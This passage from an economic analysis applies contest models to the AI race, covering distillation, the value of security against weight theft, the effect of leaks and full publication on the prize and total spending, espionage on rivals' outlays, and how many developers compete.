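There is more public evidence about copied outputs than about stolen weights. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. A TIME article, reposted on SemiWiki, says some users had found DeepSeek's model describing itself as ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of deliberate copying, since a model could also learn to describe itself that way from web pages that contain ChatGPT's answers. In the same article, the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim says he would expect the gap between American and Chinese models to be bigger without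 distillation.

Anthropic has called on policymakers to disrupt Chinese laboratories' efforts to distil American models and to tighten controls on the laboratories' access to chips. The company has a commercial interest in both measures, but they would affect different inputs to the calculation. The first would make catching up more expensive, and the second would limit how much a recipient could spend.

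If a follower has kept up through distillation, the small gap between models is probably weaker evidence of its viability than it seems. A follower can learn cheaply from a stronger model's answers, but once it catches up, it has no stronger model to learn from. If only the first to reach a new level wins the prize, a low cost of imitation does not imply a low unit cost in the contest.

The probability that weights will be stolen is harder to estimate, partly because a company may not discover a theft or may not disclose it. An analyst can still calculate the value of better security for any assumed probability. Suppose a security programme lowers the chance of the leak in the example from 30% to 10%. With a $100 billion prize, the leak would raise total outlay by $4.7 billion, so the programme reduces expected spending by about $940 million. This reduction is the programme's whole value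 only if the spending is pure waste and the leak does no other harm.

### The reward for leading

The calculations so far hold the prize fixed. If developers expect others to copy whatever they build, winning is worth less, and under Tullock's rule each developer's spending falls in proportion to the prize.

| Effect of the leak on the rival | Fall in the prize that cancels the rise in total effective effort |
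|---|---|
| Cost of 1.4, can spend only 0.02V | 1.1% |
| Cost of 1.4, no limit | 4.2% |
| Cost of 1, no limit | 12.5% |

Suppose the winner has a 10% chance of losing half the prize to imitators, which makes the prize worth 5% less on average. If the rival's cost also falls to 1.4, total effective effort is 0.620 times the original prize, slightly less than the 0.625 before the leak. The incumbents would cut back even if the leak they feared never happened.

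Contestants compete for the difference between winning and losing, so gains to the losers also reduce the effective prize. If copying reduced the winner's prize from $100 billion to $85 billion and gave each of three losers $5 billion, the effective prize would be $80 billion.

Some evidence suggests that free models put pressure on prices. Mozilla reports that the best open model is three points behind the closed leader on one index and costs 60% as much. In AISI's tests, one long cyber exercise cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro performed less well. Despite this competition, Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing by about four times a year. The value of leading may have grown for other reasons, or developers may expect the final prize to be much harder to copy than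 today's models.

A leader that fears a leak might also speed up to profit from its advantage while it lasts. The static model leaves this out because each contestant chooses its outlay only once.

### Publishing everything at once

Full publication might slow the race more than any partial leak would. Gan shows that if all racing laboratories immediately published all their capability findings, they would slow to the pace that a common rule would set, even without one.

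All the laboratories would then work from one shared frontier. No laboratory could get ahead by doing more research, so the contest for the commercial prize would no longer reward speed. This would account for only part of the slowdown to the common rule's pace. The rest would come from the way publication spreads the danger. With separate frontiers, a laboratory that speeds up gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but, on Gan's definition, bears only a third of the danger it adds. With a shared frontier, its extra research brings everyone's arrival forward, and raises the danger, by only a third as much as the same increase by all three would. Because both effects are reduced by the same fraction, the laboratory weighs benefit and danger in the same proportion as the industry does.

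Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this. A laboratory that publishes late keeps a head start, and in Gan's calibration, a three-month head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.25. Laboratories can also keep some research private, which again gives them a reason to hurry. Finally, published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

Today's open-weight models are far from the ideal. Mozilla found that the four highest-scoring models on a leading index were closed, and that none of 16 notable open releases included the full recipe for its training data. Developers mostly publish finished products, some months behind the frontier, and keep some of the research private.

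Theft is even further from Gan's ideal, because only the thief learns from it and the victim can still get ahead of its other rivals. The result on publication is therefore no reason to expect weak security to slow the race. It does support part of the argument about the prize, since a laboratory gains less from a discovery if its rivals soon have it too.

### Learning what rivals spend

Espionage can reveal a developer's spending as well as its technology, and seeing one another's spending can make contestants spend more in total. In an example from Hinnosaar (2019), *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures*, three equal contestants together spend 75% of the prize if two of them see what the third has spent before choosing their own spending, compared with 66.7% if none of them see the others' spending.

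A contestant who knows that others are watching spends more to discourage them. The others cut back, but by less than the contestant adds. If they cut back by more, the contestant could spend even more and total spending would fall. That would make it better off, so its original outlay could not have been an equilibrium.

In this example, showing one contestant's outlay to the other two raises dissipation by 8.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for the leak that cut a rival's cost to 1.4. Information about spending can therefore matter as much as technology, but it has no effect with two equal contestants, as *Optimal Sequential Contests* notes, or if the spying is secret. A developer that does not suspect it is being watched has no reason to spend more, and in the model the spy sees only the outlay it already expected.

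Hinnosaar assumes that contestants are identical and that each chooses its effort only once, but AI developers differ and revise their spending all the time. Much of that spending is also visible without espionage, as the published estimate of Anthropic's computing bill shows. So a spy in the race for advanced AI would probably have a smaller additional effect than the example suggests.

### How many developers are there to join?

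In 2019, economists used a contest model to argue that the number of teams racing for AGI would probably never be very large. In the model, each team maximises its chance of winning, as long as it expects at least to break even. The team with the best combination of technology and cost spends so much that no weaker team can break even, so only that team and any that exactly equal it compete. As evidence, the economists noted that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning.

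The number has stayed fairly small. In Epoch AI's scores for models released up to May 2026, at least five developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot) had a model within eight points of the leader, a gap of about four months. Alibaba and Z.ai were within ten points. Patents were a poor guide to which companies would lead, since only Google was in both groups.

The model's explanation fits less well, because developers with very different resources are competing, including DeepSeek with about 1% of the world's advanced computing power. The raffle allows for this, since a weaker contestant can be active as long as it is not too far behind. The 2019 model can also produce two unequal competitors if the stronger one maximises profit and so spends less. Some developers may also be competing for something other than first place, such as customers in their home market, and so could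 remain active even if they fail the participation test.

If a leak made a newcomer as strong as each of five equal leaders, dissipation in a raffle would rise by only about 3 percentage points, compared with 17 in a two-developer race. A leak today could therefore increase total spending less than it could in a two-developer race, unless the recipient becomes much stronger than the others or the leak changes how dangerously they all compete.
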